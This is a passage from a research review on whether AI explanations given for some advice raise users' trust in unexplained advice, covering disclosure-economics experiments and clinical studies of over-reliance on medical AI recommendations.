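People also seem to assume that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) which found that people assume this of language models even where it does not apply. This habit should protect against spillover, because a doctor who finds a patient difficult will expect the tool to be less reliable too. But it would not make her cautious about a patient who looks routine to her and falls outside the tool's rules.

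The same habit implies that an error on an easy task should reduce trust more than an error on a hard one, since a machine that fails at something simple seems unlikely to manage anything harder. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with real money in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new tasks, each paying $0.50 if it succeeded.

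More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy tasks bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen them on hard tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. In a questionnaire, however, easy errors lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them significantly more than hard errors did. Anthis and colleagues note that Dreyfuss and Raux, and separately Papenmeier and colleagues, had found that easy errors lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than hard ones did.

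The two sets of results may differ because participants gave estimates in the earlier studies, while this one measured willingness to pay. The error pattern was also easy to learn, because all the errors fell at one end of the difficulty scale and participants saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid. A participant who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving her average bid about the same. Anthis and colleagues planned the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

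If failures on easy cases do not reduce trust more than failures on hard ones, the argument for spillover is slightly stronger, because people may pay more attention to the number of successes than to where they occurred. A tool with a long record of success on routine patients would then gain trust for difficult patients too.

### Relying more on hard cases without trusting more

Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, are the only researchers here who varied explanation as well as difficulty. They analysed data from 392 people who searched a map of social media posts for signs of an epidemic, most of them with help from an AI that suggested which posts to open. About 36% of the posts concerned illness in the easy version and about 9% in the hard version. Suggestions appeared alone, with the AI's confidence, with the keyword that had most influenced the AI, or with both.

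People followed more batches of suggestions in the hard version than in the easy one (57% against 50%), even though the AI was less accurate there. Irrelevant suggestions were rare in both versions but made up a larger share of those accepted in the hard one (3.0% against 1.5%). Yet people's stated trust was, if anything, slightly lower in the hard version. Neither keywords nor confidence scores measurably changed trust or the use of suggestions at either level of difficulty.

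Each participant saw only one level of difficulty and one kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations on easy cases affect behaviour on hard ones. The hard version was also unusual in that relevant posts were rarer, but judging a single post was no harder. People could check any suggestion by reading the post, which took a few seconds, so a keyword gave them little reason to trust the AI's judgement.

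The study shows that people can rely more on a system in hard conditions without trusting it more. One explanation is lower self-confidence. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people delegated less when they felt surer of themselves, even after the researchers controlled for how accurate participants thought the assistant was. A doctor facing a difficult case is less sure of herself, so she may rely more on the tool without trusting it more. This extra reliance is not spillover, because it would also appear in a group that never saw explanations.

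### What an explanation could add to a success

Except for Ha and colleagues' study, these experiments varied what people saw a system get right or wrong. They suggest that people carry part of their impression of a system from one task to another, more when the tasks look alike and probably less when going from easy tasks to hard ones. Vafa and colleagues leave the effect of explanations on such inferences to future work.

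An explanation might lead people to trust a system in a wider range of cases than a success does, because it suggests a method. A teacher who sees a pupil correctly add 17 and 15 learns little about whether he can add eight-digit numbers. If he also shows how he lines up the columns and carries the tens, she can infer that the same steps will work on longer sums. A series of right answers alone would take much longer to convince her.

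In terms of Soh and colleagues' model, seeing the method makes easy and hard tasks look more similar. In the first worked example, raising the similarity from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the rise in trust from 2 points to 15 for the same system performance. The reported asymmetry between easy and hard tasks might therefore matter much less when successes are explained.

Whether trust extends to harder cases would depend on the explanation. "Normal heart rate, no swelling, no recent surgery" describes a checklist for ruling out clots in healthy people. A thoughtful doctor might conclude that the checklist is of little use for a patient with cancer and lung disease, whose heart rate could be high for several reasons. The explanation would then limit the spread of trust by making this patient look less like the one in the explained case. A doctor who notices only that the tool gives sound medical reasons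 might conclude that it reasons soundly about everyone. The competence-signal account predicts the second reaction, and the checking account is closer to the first.

Whether the inference is justified depends on how the system works, and two different designs can look identical on the screen. In one, a single model decides every case and the tool hides the reasons when its confidence is low, so the reasons on easy cases are some evidence of how it handles hard ones. In the other, a hybrid, they are almost no evidence, because the rules that produced them do not apply to the patients whose cases go to the black box. The doctor would be trusting the hybrid on hard cases because of a method that it does not use there.

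A small change to Soh and colleagues' experiment would test whether explanations carry trust to harder tasks further than success alone. All participants would watch the machine succeed at the same easy tasks, but only half would also see an explanation of how it did them. Both groups would rate their trust in the machine on harder tasks before and after, which would avoid the problem with gaps between ratings. A larger rise in the group that saw explanations would mean that explanations do carry trust further. Adding a third group, whose explanations list facts about each task without suggesting a general method, would show whether the effect depends on the method.

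## What users conclude from a missing explanation

Explanations might lead the doctor to trust the AI's advice for harder patients too, but she also sees that this advice comes without explanations. If she takes their absence as a warning, her wariness would counteract trust spillover and could even reverse it. Economists have a theory of how people should react when someone who could share information withholds it.

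### Why silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose used cars have quality scores from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each seller knows their car's score and can either prove it with a certificate or show nothing. Sellers want buyers to believe the score is as high as possible.

1. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect a 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 do better by showing the certificate.
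2. Silence now means a 1, 2 or 3, so buyers expect a 2. Sellers with a 3 start showing theirs.
3. Silence now means a 1 or 2, so buyers expect 1.5. Sellers with a 2 start showing theirs.
4. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers treat silence as a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. A missing explanation has a similar meaning in a confidence-gated tool, which shows reasons only when its confidence is high. Suppose the clot tool gives equal amounts of advice at 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% confidence, and these figures match how often it is right. If it shows reasons only when its confidence is above 80%, its explained advice is right 90% of the time and its unexplained advice 65%.

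| What the doctor makes of a missing explanation | Accuracy she expects |
|---|---|
| She judges the advice by the explained cases | 90% |
| She thinks it means nothing and uses the tool's overall accuracy | 75% |
| She knows the threshold | 65% |
| She assumes the worst | 55% |

Only the third estimate is correct. A doctor who is right 70% of the time on her own should keep her answer when she and the tool disagree (assuming their errors are independent), but the first two estimates would lead her to switch. A doctor who is right 60% of the time should switch, but with the last estimate she would not.

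Assuming the worst about unexplained advice would make sense if the developers kept changing the threshold to make the tool look good. Doctors who know the threshold is 80% expect unexplained advice to be 65% accurate, so the developers could make advice in the 75% group look better by explaining it. The same would then be true of the 65% group, until only the 55% group had no explanations. A fixed threshold prevents this unravelling because the 75% group stays unexplained. Full unravelling is therefore the wrong standard for most clinical tools, and a doctor can trust unexplained advice too little as well as too much.

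### What the doctor would have to know

To judge correctly from a missing explanation how accurate the tool is likely to be, the doctor has to notice that the explanation is missing and know that the tool could have given one. She also has to know that the tool's confidence determined whether it gave an explanation, and that its confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy. A doctor who has never read the manual may not know any of this.

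In a hybrid of rules and a black box, even a well-informed doctor can be wrong to treat a missing explanation as a bad sign. The black box gives no reasons even when it is confident, so a missing explanation means only that no rule matched the patient. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that unravelling, in which receivers assume the worst about undisclosed information, can break down when they are unsure whether the sender has anything to disclose, or when disclosure is costly. Both conditions may apply to a hybrid. In Wang's fundraising example, the unexplained predictions were almost certainly more accurate than the explained ones, so it would have been a mistake to be wary of them.

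The argument also assumes that senders cannot lie. A certificate proves the car's score, but a language model's fluent explanation does not prove that its answer is right. If a tool can produce plausible reasons for any advice, the doctor learns little about the quality of the advice from whether the tool explains it.

### How much people infer from silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game based on the theory. A sender sees a secret number and either reveals it truthfully or sends nothing, and a receiver then guesses the number. Senders earn more when the guess is high, and receivers earn more when it is accurate. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when the sender sent nothing.

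Farina and Leccese repeated one version of this game and added another that looks more like a partially explained system. They had 120 students play 50 rounds each, with numbers from 1 to 5 and no feedback on results. Half the students played with one secret number and half with two independent ones, of which the sender could reveal both, one or neither. In the two-number version, a receiver might see a 5 beside the words "No message". Farina and Leccese expected this contrast to make receivers more suspicious.

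| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Senders revealed a 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| Senders revealed a 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| Senders revealed a 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| Senders revealed a 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Senders revealed a 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Average hidden number | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Receivers' typical guess after silence | about 3 | about 3 |

The average hidden numbers follow from the rates above them. Someone who knew only that the numbers run from 1 to 5 would guess 3, so receivers drew almost no conclusion from a number being withheld. Seeing one number revealed and the other withheld did not make receivers in the two-number game more sceptical when they were asked directly what they believed about the hidden numbers.

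Senders wrongly expected receivers to be more suspicious in the two-number game, so they revealed 1s and 2s about twice as often (33.4% against 16.5%). The developers of a clinical tool could make the same mistake if they assume that doctors will naturally take more care with advice that lacks reasons.

Several other experiments found that people infer too little from silence. In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) let people consult others and gave the game a realistic context, but neither change made receivers noticeably more sceptical. Farina and Leccese also cite evidence from real markets, including nutrition labels, restaurant hygiene grades and films that studios release without first showing them to critics.

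Experience can correct the error. When Jin and colleagues gave players feedback after each round and had them switch between the two roles, senders came close to revealing everything, which makes sense only if staying silent no longer helped them. Doctors have fewer chances to learn this way, because they never take the developer's role and may not hear what happened to a "clot unlikely" patient they sent home.

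The games may overstate how much doctors would infer. The students knew that senders profited from high guesses, whereas a doctor has less reason to suspect that a hospital's software is designed to hide bad news. "No message" is also harder to overlook than an empty panel. But a doctor knows much more about patients than the students knew about the numbers, and may recognise a hard case without help from the tool.

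### From ignoring silence to trusting more

Trust spillover goes further than ignoring silence. Receivers who guessed 3 ignored silence, like the doctor who falls back on the tool's overall accuracy of 75%. With spillover, her estimate would move from there towards the 90% she has seen on explained cases. The two-number game could not properly produce this effect, because the numbers were independent and a visible 5 was no evidence about the hidden number.

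In a newer experiment, reported in *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal correlated with the sender's number. As the signal became more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers' guesses when a sender disclosed nothing rose towards the signal. Some of that rise was justified, since the signal carried information. But receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal, because it discouraged senders from disclosing. The loss was greatest when the correlation was moderate, enough to change receivers' beliefs but not enough for the signal to replace the number itself.

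A tool's good record on patients for whom it explained its advice might act like such a signal. The record is moderately informative about the hard patients, and it could make the doctor think more highly of unexplained advice. This is an analogy, since Chen and Jin did not study explanations or AI advice.

### Hidden and highlighted AI content

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) also tested what happens when an AI system shows some information and withholds the rest. Do and Geyer asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists using AI-written biographies of little-known people. About 43% of the facts in each biography were wrong. Each participant read four biographies in one of five formats and judged whether a statement about each person was true, with the option of checking a Wikipedia link. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI.

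| Format | Trust (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts replaced with "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the AI most when it hid the doubtful parts of a biography, even when a visible mark showed that something was missing. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people treat gaps as a warning, because removing the doubtful parts also removed the errors. Participants rated these biographies as more correct (3.77 against 3.15), so much of the extra trust was probably deserved. In the clot tool, by contrast, hiding the reasons leaves the doubtful advice on the screen.

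The blue highlighting is a closer match to a partially explained system. It left the original text unchanged but marked the reliable parts, much as such a system gives reasons only for its safer advice. Comparing the highlighted text with the original is therefore like comparing group B with group A. Trust and the share of correct judgements were almost the same for both texts. Do and Geyer also report no significant difference in how often people accepted false statements, which came from the unmarked parts. The marks seem to have produced neither spillover nor wariness, or the two effects cancelled out.

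The experiment had 27 people in one group and 30 in the other, though, so it could have missed a difference of almost half a point in trust. The highlights indicated reliability and did not give reasons. Participants in these groups could also check for themselves by opening a Wikipedia link, which they did more than half of the time, while a doctor with a difficult case usually has no such way to check.

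The orange highlighting was an explicit warning about the doubtful parts, but it didn't improve people's judgements. It may have worsened them, although the drop from 78% to 66% was not statistically significant. If an explicit warning has so little effect, an implied one, such as a missing explanation, probably has less.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied missing information about whole systems. Their 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which the researchers call lemons, were right 15% of the time. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label but nothing about the quality of the training data, so a third of the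 lemons looked as accurate as the good systems.

The labels helped people pick fewer lemons when choosing between systems, but did not change how often they delegated. When nine of the ten systems were lemons, a system with a high accuracy label had only a one in four chance of being good. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%, so delegating to that system would give the right answer about 34% of the time (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 15%), which is worse than tossing a coin. Participants with and without labels still delegated about a third of their decisions, even though they learned the result each time.

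People avoided a system with a visibly bad label but did not allow enough for what a good label left out. The study hid data quality for every system, so the missing information did not set any one system apart. It therefore doesn't quite test silence in the economists' sense.

In a comparison group of 30 people who saw both kinds of information, participants could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. People may be reluctant to delegate to an AI even when no information is missing. The comparison with group A matters because a doctor who rejects unexplained advice may generally prefer her own judgement.

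### When users want a reason

A missing explanation can worry users only if they wanted one. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 single people tried an invented dating site. The site told them it normally finds five "Top Picks", then gave them two, five or ten. It explained its matching in detail, briefly or not at all.

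According to *To explain or not?*, Penn State's account of the study, people who got the expected five trusted the system without an explanation of how it worked, while those who got only two needed a detailed explanation to trust it. The sources differ on people who got ten. Penn State reports that a simple explanation increased their trust, but the paper's abstract attributes the increase to detailed explanations. In both accounts, people wanted an explanation when the result surprised them, even if the surprise was pleasant.

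If doctors react similarly, a missing explanation will bother them mainly when the advice contradicts their own view. A doctor who already suspected a clot may not notice that "Clot likely" came without reasons, but one who was about to send the patient home will want to know why. Switch rates would capture this wariness where it is strongest, but they would miss any added trust when the doctor and the tool agree. That trust might lead her to skip a further check without changing her answer.

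Some users become suspicious of an AI's unexplained decisions even if they have never seen it explain one. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved problems with an AI that made some of the moves and gave no reasons for them. Five participants stressed the need for explanations, and one felt that the AI would "choose incorrect moves on purpose". Such suspicion would lower reliance in both group A and group B, so it would not count as negative spillover.

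Other users do not want reasons. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people weigh how useful an explanation would be, how it would make them feel and how much it would help them understand, and that they may avoid one that could reveal a distressing risk. Harvard's D3 research institute similarly warns that people may avoid available explanations. When a tool explains only on request, users therefore learn nothing about its advice from a missing explanation.

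### Who should become wary, and who more trusting

A doctor is most likely to be wary of unexplained advice if she knows that the tool withholds reasons when its confidence is low, sees a clear notice that the reasons are missing, and disagrees with the advice. Regular updates on patient outcomes would also help, because she could notice that unexplained advice fails more often even if she didn't work out why.

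Explanations are more likely to increase a user's trust in unexplained advice when the user is new or hurried, has seen many sensible reasons, doesn't know why some are missing, and finds the advice unsurprising. The increase should also be more likely when the interface leaves the explanation space blank or presents explained and unexplained advice in the same confident style.

These predictions are inferences. The evidence that feedback matters comes from games with numbers, and the evidence that surprise matters comes from a dating site. No experiment cited here told only some users the rule for when explanations are omitted. The games do make it doubtful that people will become wary without prompting, since most receivers failed to draw a much simpler conclusion with money at stake.

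In the confidence-gated example, a doctor who drew the right conclusion would expect 35 of every 100 pieces of unexplained advice to be wrong, but she could not tell from the missing explanations which 35.

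## What the clinical studies show

Most clinical experiments on AI explanations compare clinicians who always see explanations with clinicians who never do. This comparison shows how explanations change medical decisions, but it cannot measure trust spillover. One research team has also used it to argue that regulators should let tools explain only their more confident advice, but that argument depends on how clinicians treat the unexplained advice.

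### A prescribing experiment

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students 15 cases each, or 3,855 decisions in total. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was right. The AI advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which picked the right drug for 73.4% of the 817 exam questions in the pool. The students were right 61.7% of the time on a short test without help.

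Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, once before the advice and once after it. A payment rule rewarded honest estimates. Accuracy in this study means the share of points a student put on the right drug.

The researchers varied whether the advice named one drug or the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and whether it included a paragraph of medical reasoning. Each student stayed in one of the four resulting groups, so nobody saw both explained and unexplained advice.

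| Accuracy after the advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 68.1% | 72.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 67.7% | 70.4% |

Explanations helped on average, but only because the AI was usually right.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

Weighting the two rows by how often each occurs gives an average gain of 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points.

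The effects were much larger when the student and the AI disagreed. Among students whose first choice was wrong when the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. Among those whose first choice was right when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. In both cases, explanations made students more willing to follow the AI's advice, changing accuracy by about 14 percentage points, but there was no sign that students had become better at judging that advice.

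Wrong advice made students' answers much worse even when it came without an explanation. Judging from the averages, about three in ten students had the right drug as their first choice in the cases the AI got wrong. After seeing only the AI's recommendation, students put an average of 14.3% on the right drug.

### Treating the AI as more accurate than it is

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a modified version of Bayes' rule. A student who knows how often the AI is right should shift her estimate towards its recommendation by a definite amount. In their model, an explanation multiplies the weight of the recommendation by

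ψ = exp(λq),

where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. They call ψ the persuasiveness weight. Without an explanation, it is 1.

Suppose a student puts 60% on drug A, 10% on drug B and 30% on the other three, and the AI recommends B.

| | Before the advice | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation (ψ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60% | 30% | 20% |
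| Drug B | 10% | 55% | 71% |

The explanation raises her accuracy by 16 points if B is right and lowers it by about 11 if A is right. The same weight has opposite effects because, in this model, a language model's explanations seem equally good whether its answer is right or wrong. This is an assumption, and it will not always hold. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, some of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves.

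To measure over-reliance, the researchers worked backwards from each student's change of mind to the AI accuracy that would have justified it. For example, a student who goes from 30% to 85% on the recommended drug has acted as if the AI were right 77% of the time. (The paper gives about 85% for this example, which does not follow from its own formula.)

| Accuracy implied by students' changes of mind | No explanation | Explanation |
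|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students who saw explanations treated the AI as if it were 88.2% accurate, when its true accuracy was 73%. The paper's abstract emphasises this 15.2-point gap, but students who saw no explanations already overrated the AI by 10.9 points on the same cases, so explanations added only 4.3 points.

Another measure from this experiment is more relevant to spillover. Before seeing the advice on each case, students predicted how much it would sharpen their estimates. The researchers scored each prediction from 0 (expecting to learn nothing) to 1 (expecting to become certain). In cases where the AI turned out to be right, the average score was 0.815 with explanations and 0.782 without them. In cases where it turned out to be wrong, the averages were 0.773 and 0.746. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and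 only barely.

When students made these predictions, they had not yet seen the AI's answer or its reasons for that case. The higher scores must therefore have come from explanations they had seen on earlier cases, or from knowing that another explanation was coming. Only the earlier explanations could cause spillover. The existing data could help separate the two, because students made their first prediction before seeing any explanations. If the gap between the groups existed on the first case and never grew, experience with explanations probably contributed little to it.

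### Explanations beside probabilities

Khanna and colleagues report that misleading explanations hurt students' accuracy more when the students saw probabilities, contrary to the researchers' expectation that probabilities would protect them. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points for students who saw probabilities (from 18.2% to 11.6%) and by 3.1 points for those who saw a single drug (from 10.4% to 7.3%).

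The difference between these two effects is 3.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The students who saw a single drug were also less accurate without explanations, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Even with explanations, students who saw probabilities put slightly more on the right drug than those who saw a single drug without an explanation.

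The format with probabilities also showed a second drug, which may sometimes have been the right one, although the paper treats the two formats as carrying the same information. Probabilities seem to have made students more cautious, and explanations removed much of that caution. When wrong advice came with probabilities, 63.5% of responses showed over-reliance without explanations and 76.2% with them. The higher rate was about the same as for students who saw a single drug.

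### The value of explaining only confident advice

Khanna and colleagues use their results to compare several policies. Explaining all advice gains 3.3 points over explaining none. They treat this as the policy of the EU's AI Act, although Article 13 does not require reasons for each output. They estimate a gain of 4.4 points from explaining advice only when the AI's confidence is above 85%, and recommend that regulators allow such thresholds.

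A tool with this threshold would explain only some of its advice, but no student in the experiment used such a tool. The 4.4 points come from comparing students who always saw explanations with students who never did. The estimate therefore assumes no spillover to the unexplained advice below the threshold.

The comparison also has a simpler problem. The threshold covers 52% of cases, and the AI is right in 74.4% of those. For these cases, the paper lists a gain of 6.8 points when the AI is right and a loss of 2.5 when it is wrong:

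0.744 × 6.8 − 0.256 × 2.5 = 4.4.

The 4.4 points are therefore the average gain per explained case. If there is no spillover, the other 48% of cases gain nothing, so the average gain over all cases is 0.52 × 4.4 = 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining every case.

The 4.4 points are probably not an average over all cases. If they were, the 6.8 points would be an average over all the cases where the AI is right, and only about 53% of those would come with an explanation. Each explained case would then have to gain about 12.9 points, but students without explanations already averaged 87.4% when the AI was right, which leaves room for only 12.6.

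The same correction applies to two other policies the paper compares. One gives explanations only to the less competent half of students, and the other, an impossible ideal, gives them only when the AI is right.

| Policy | Gain in the paper | Share of cases explained | Gain averaged over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything | 3.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
| Explain only confident advice | 4.4 | 52% | 2.3 |
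| Explain only to less competent students | 4.7 | 50% | 2.4 |
| Explain only right advice | 6.3 | 73% | 4.6 |

Averaged over all cases, explaining everything beats both selective policies Khanna and colleagues recommend. The policy based on competence at least avoids spillover, since each person sees explanations either always or never. But the evidence that explanations help weaker students more is thin, significant only at the 10% level.

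If the gain from explaining only confident advice were 4.4 points over all cases, that policy would be 1.1 points ahead of explaining everything. Spillover would cancel this lead if it worsened decisions by 1.1 / 0.48 = 2.3 points per unexplained case. With the corrected figure, the policy is 1.0 point behind before any spillover. Spillover would have to improve decisions by about 2 points per unexplained case for the policy to catch up, which is as much as explaining those cases would have improved them.

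The estimates are also too imprecise to rank the policies reliably. The standard errors are 1.3 points for explaining everything and 1.4 for explaining only confident advice. The dollar values also contain an error. The paper values explaining everything at $1.82 billion a year, based on 500 million diagnoses and $11,000 per error, but 3.3% of 500 million diagnoses at $11,000 each comes to about $182 billion.

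The 85% confidence threshold barely separates reliable advice from unreliable advice. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases above the threshold and 73.4% of all cases, which implies about 72.3% for the rest. It was also clearly overconfident, since its accuracy above the threshold was well below 85%. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about a tool that explains only its easy cases.

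If spillover had the same effects as explanations, only weaker, it would probably help these students. Explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong, so the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 44% of the time. The unexplained advice here would be right far more often than that. The balance could be quite different for doctors who know more than these students.

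### Practising clinicians and faulty explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. Clinicians diagnosed patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone, and each worked through nine written cases.

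The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which some of the models were deliberately biased. One relied on irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80, and its explanations highlighted this. According to a Patient Safety Learning summary (2023) with the same title, accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline with a standard model and its explanations. It fell by 11.3% with biased predictions, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

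No clinician saw both explained and unexplained predictions, so the study does not measure spillover. It does give reason to doubt that explanations will teach doctors what a tool is good at, which would be a beneficial form of spillover. These clinicians could see evidence that a model was relying on the wrong information, and it did not noticeably help them, so they are unlikely to learn much about a tool's weaknesses from sensible explanations on easy cases.

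*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found only a weak link between clinicians' trust and the content of an AI's explanations. When a clinician and the AI made the same diagnosis, the overlap between the features they gave as reasons had a correlation of only 0.087 with the clinician's trust. One would expect a stronger correlation if clinicians were checking the AI's reasons against their own.

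The form of an explanation may affect trust. In *Care to Explain*, Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024) had physicians read chest X-rays with a simulated AI that gave either local explanations, which marked the suspicious area on the image, or global ones, which showed similar images from earlier patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians read eight cases each. They placed more "simple trust" in advice with local explanations, whether it was right or wrong, although the result was only just significant (adjusted p = 0.048). The type of explanation made no clear difference to how useful they rated the AI or how confident they said they were in the diagnosis. A trust questionnaire might therefore miss an effect on how physicians use the advice.

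All the advice in this experiment came with an explanation, but some explanations were vaguer than others, which resembles explaining only some of the advice. RSNA's *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, from the radiology society that published the study, reports that explanations were more specific when the AI's confidence was 80–94% than when it was 65–79%. For example, local explanations had tighter boxes around the suspicious area when confidence was higher. To test spillover, researchers could remove the vaguer explanations and add a group that sees no explanations.

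### When step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found more encouraging results than Khanna and colleagues did. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and all four groups diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. GPT-4 gave the second group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

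Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Some of that advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where all versions of the advice were right or all were wrong, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with only the diagnosis, and the researchers found no significant effect of reasoning.

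Step-by-step reasoning from the AI did not make radiologists noticeably more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they gave the AI's answer 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. With the list of five, they gave its top answer 80.0% of the time. The AI got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong in each format, and they were different cases, so these rates partly depend on which cases those were.

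The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of experience and could compare each step with the scan in front of them, whereas Khanna and colleagues' students had to judge an argument about drugs from memory. This difference fits the evidence from mazes and logic questions, where explanations reduced errors if people could easily check them. It also suggests that studies of students may overstate the harm explanations would do to specialists.

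Each radiologist saw only one format. The group shown the bare diagnosis sometimes also got a very brief explanation, so it unintentionally used a partially explained system. Spitzer and colleagues did not compare that group's explained and unexplained cases, and the explanations were probably too slight for a comparison to reveal much.

### Automation bias without a test of reasons

Other experiments varied the quality of the advice or what people knew about the system, but not whether the advice came with reasons. They show how easily people follow a medical AI's wrong advice, a tendency that any trust spillover would add to.

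The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Melina Kunar and colleagues. More than 600 people had a short training and then looked for cancer in specially designed mammograms. A computer aid marked suspicious areas and was accurate on 33%, 66% or 83% of the images, depending on the group. "Transparency" meant telling participants this figure, which the researchers did for some groups and not others.

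Knowing the aid's accuracy did not reduce the number of missed cancers. It increased false alarms in the groups with the two less accurate aids, made people more willing to report cancer, and reduced d′, a measure of how well they could tell images with cancer from images without it. Even people who knew that the aid was accurate only a third of the time raised more false alarms than people who did not know its accuracy.

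The experiment did not show participants an explanation for any mark, so it does not test spillover from explanations. But an accuracy figure applies to every output, so it can affect trust in all of them without spillover. A hospital that tells doctors a tool's overall accuracy to correct their expectations could instead make them rely more on the tool.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosis worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

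Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, they must have lowered scores on them by about 28 points on average.

The trial could show whether distrust spreads from one case to another, though it did not vary whether advice came with reasons. Both groups received good recommendations on the other three cases. If physicians who had received erroneous recommendations used the good ones less than the other group did, their distrust had spread. If they used them just as much, they probably had not noticed the errors. The order of the cases would matter, because an error can affect only the cases that follow it.

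*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. To establish the system's credibility, the first ten suggestions were all correct, as a tool's might be on easy cases. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
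|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the first ten suggestions, so we can't tell whether seeing them led to these errors. Radiologists might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often from the start. Adding that group, and another that saw reasons for the first ten suggestions, would show how much a good record contributes to the errors and whether explanations add to that effect.

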